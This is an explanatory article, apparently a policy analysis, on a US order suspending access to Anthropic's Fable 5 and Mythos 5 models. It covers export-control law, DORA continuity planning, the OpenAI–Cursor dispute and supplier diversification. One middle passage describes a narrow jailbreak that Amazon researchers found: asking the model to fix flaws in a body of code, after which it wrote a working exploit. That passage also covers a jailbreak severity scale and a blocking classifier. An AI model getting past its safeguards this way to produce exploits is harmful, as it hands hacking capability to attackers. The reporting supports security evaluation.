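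It is doubtful that answering a prompt releases anything, since a Fable 5 user receives text, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce concluded that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

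The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein describes another possible argument, that a model's answers are controlled technology when they contain information needed to build, for instance, hacking tools. This argument would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

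The objections seem stronger, at least for ordinary users. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does little to explain a ban on an office worker in Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably had little left to undo.

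Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application can go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, so an official needs less agreement to impose a worldwide licence requirement than to decide on one customer's licence.

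### Thousands of hours of tests and one report

Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the time that narrower bypasses probably existed and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

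Amazon's researchers found a narrow technique, which Anthropic described as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic mentioned that exploit in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), but not in its first statement, which described only minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

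Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the less capable ones. Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

These findings are consistent, because a model can have a narrow jailbreak even if a long search finds no universal one. The two sides disagreed about how much a narrow one mattered. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese hackers achieves very little. That argument is strong, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, in its own defence.

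The better argument for the order is that a cautious official might reasonably have inferred from the bypass that worse ones were still to be found. Fable 5's safeguards are the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5, and someone got past them within three days of the launch, despite all the earlier testing. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the argument that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the conservative course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

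Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, the centre that tested the DeepSeek models, makes such assessments for the department. Weakness in the original safeguards had prompted the order, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both those safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

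### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column below gives rough, unofficial readings of the Amazon bypass on each criterion, based on Anthropic's description.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's bypass |
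|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further, since weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | Probably few |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Unclear, though the model wrote one exploit |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Perhaps easily, since the request was ordinary |

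The assessor adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the result for special reasons but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find or use.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass was a CJS-0. Sacks would presumably have given it a high score for capability gain. The scale wouldn't have made them agree, but it would have narrowed much of their dispute to whether other available tools could do the same thing. An independent laboratory could have checked that over a weekend.

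Because the scale measures jailbreaks against existing tools, the same jailbreak can score lower over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for judging one jailbreak, but each powerful model that companies release also raises the baseline, so a bypass can become less severe on the scale while the total hacking ability available to the public grows.

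The companies drafting the scale also sell AI models or access to them, so they benefit if most jailbreaks score low. A score also doesn't bind a government. A score would have limited Commerce in June only if a law had, for example, let the department suspend a model for a CJS-3 but not for a CJS-1.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but which also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its announcement didn't give the number of harmless requests flagged, but these requests are so common that even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose 100 in every million coding requests use the technique, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 99 of the 100 requests that use the technique and about 10,000 harmless ones. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, so programmers would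 usually get a weaker answer rather than none.

### What customers lost and what they could do

Most customers outside the United States probably lost little. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, too short for a careful organisation to build an important service on it. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, which was somewhat weaker at coding. Early coverage included no estimate of any customer's losses.

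Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were worse off, because they might have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every tool that called either model, including through another vendor's product, and to disable or reroute those tools. It also warned companies to check their data rules, promises to their own customers and any sector regulation before switching to another model.

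Foreign cybersecurity teams that relied on Mythos 5 had the most to lose, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Approved American organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained access from 26 June. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including international ones. A European power company might have had to wait for a tool that its American counterparts were already using to find flaws in the same software.

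### A bank's exit plan on a Friday night

European banks, insurers and other financial firms must already plan for losing a technology supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, and test it. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the firm moves. DORA also requires separate continuity plans for sudden disruptions, tested at least once a year.

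Suppose the Frankfurt bank that refused Ana a loan had classed consumer lending as a critical function, and that the June order had covered the model behind its credit scores. The letter reached Anthropic at 11.21 p.m. Frankfurt time. Under its contract, the bank is entitled to six months of continued service after termination, but Anthropic couldn't lawfully provide it, so an exit plan that relied on those six months would fail that night.

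The bank might lose its fine-tuned version too, since the developer normally holds those weights. It would still have the loan files, so it could repeat the training on another model.

The bank's continuity plan might work better. The simplest plan sends every application to a substitute model, such as Opus 4.8, as soon as the first model stops responding. The loan service would then seem to recover within minutes, but the scores might mean something different. Suppose the bank approves applicants who score 50 or more, the substitute scores everyone 5 points lower, and 80 applicants a day would have scored between 50 and 54 on the old model. The bank would refuse all 80 each day, or 960 people over the 12 working days from 15 to 30 June.

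To prevent this, the bank could run several thousand old applications through the substitute in advance, set a new threshold, and have the responsible managers approve it. It could then switch on Saturday morning. The computing might take a few hours, but the checking and approval could easily take weeks, so a bank that starts after the withdrawal will assess loans by hand for most of an 18-day suspension.

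DORA therefore helps a bank withstand an overnight withdrawal if the bank treats it as an instruction to keep a tested replacement, but helps much less if the bank only writes a migration plan. The regulation imposes duties on the bank and requires certain terms in its contracts, but it can't give the bank a right to a service that the American government has forbidden.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access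 on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and said that Cursor wouldn't get its next model, Astra.

Developers who used Cursor therefore had 76 days to prepare, compared with a few hours in June. They could pick another company's model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's coding extension, or connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* notes that a personal account wouldn't work with several features, including autocomplete and background agents. One of Cursor's founders said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic.

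European law offered these developers little help. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have had the right to switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules don't protect customers whose provider stops serving them. It is also unsettled whether the rules cover API access to a model.

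The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access beyond 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes the agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and also gets Astra. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections over how others may use its models and their outputs.

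Both disputes ended with new commitments to the party that could cut off access. Anthropic made them to Commerce, and SpaceX made them to OpenAI. The customers who would have lost the service took no part in either negotiation. A deployer should therefore expect threats to cut off access even when neither side wants a permanent break, and shouldn't assume that a dispute between other parties will end before the deadline.

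### The "kill switch" critique

European lawmakers called Washington's power over Fable 5 a "kill switch". Their argument has three premises.

1. Foreign organisations rely on models that American companies host.
2. The American government can have such a model withdrawn at once, without public reasons or a prior hearing.
3. Those organisations can't replace the model before they suffer harm.

Foreign organisations depend on American models. The June letter showed that the government can act without warning, although the letter's legal basis was weak. A court might eventually strike down a similar order, but Anthropic complied within hours and lawsuits take much longer. A bank with a tested substitute can replace a suspended model, but a security team that needs Mythos 5 probably cannot.

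Commerce restricted only foreigners in June, so the phrase "kill switch" is slightly misleading. American customers also lost the models because Anthropic had no data on users' nationality, which Chamberlain Hrdlicka connects to the company's emphasis on privacy. Americans' loss of access may have helped foreign customers. Rozenshtein observed that a long suspension could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, so the government had its own reason to settle quickly. If providers start recording nationality in response, the next order could leave Americans' service untouched, and the government would feel less pressure to lift it.

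Supporters of the order can rightly say that a state has a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous technology from its adversaries. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But a hospital in Lyon that loses its model needs a replacement whether or not the order was justified.

The order covered only two models, but the legal theory behind it would apply to any model that Commerce considered dangerous enough. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without being ordered to. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

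Customers had substitutes for most work in June, which is the main reason the suspension did so little visible damage. However, many of the obvious substitutes were also American. The US Commerce Department left them alone because it was worried about one particular bypass. In a political dispute with a foreign country, it could restrict all of them at once.

### Assured access, several suppliers and a local model

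In an assured-access agreement, the United States would promise a country continued use of the best American models in exchange for safety and security commitments. The memo from Stanford FSI lists three obstacles. Many governments don't trust American assurances. A country also needs something to bargain with, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and threatening to withhold it may work only once, because American companies would then look for other sources. Finally, many countries care more about jobs and dependence than about the catastrophic risks that Washington would want the commitments to address.

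Lutnick's letter of 26 June suggests what such an agreement could contain. It exempted a list of named organisations and all their foreign employees, so Commerce can write exceptions by institution instead of by nationality. A foreign government could ask for its hospitals, banks and power companies to be added to a similar list before any crisis, with a minimum notice period for removal. The same government would still be making the promise and issuing the orders, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls even on Anthropic. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a Secretary's letter.

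Using several suppliers doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens and Renault both use American, European and Chinese models. European companies mostly prefer this to an all-European stack, which they expect to cost more and perform worse. The German software company SAP said in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable".

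The mix of countries matters more than the number of suppliers. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of cutting a customer off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk comes from an American order that would affect both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1%, or 25 times as high. A French bank that uses an American model gets much more protection from adding Mistral than from adding a second American model.

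A local fallback is an open-weight model that the deployer keeps ready on its own machines. No foreign order can remove weights the deployer already holds, but the fallback needs staff, chips and regular testing. Gulf News' *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access*, an opinion piece, recommends keeping business rules in separate software, so that moving a task to another model becomes "a change of configuration". This is good engineering advice, but it makes the move sound too easy, because the bank's software could switch models in a minute and still wrongly refuse 80 loan applicants a day.

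Running both models all the time would reduce that risk. If the bank sent 5% of its 1,000 daily applications to the local model as well as the hosted one, it would have about 1,000 pairs of scores after 20 working days. It could use these scores to set the fallback's threshold and to notice when either model changed. It would also find out, before it needed the fallback, whether its staff could operate the local model.

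A modest local model is good enough for loan forms and tax letters, but it can't replace Mythos 5 for a team defending a power grid. Commerce is also most likely to restrict the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and other suppliers may have nothing comparable. An assured-access agreement may be the only one of the three remedies that helps those defenders, though it depends on Washington honoring it.
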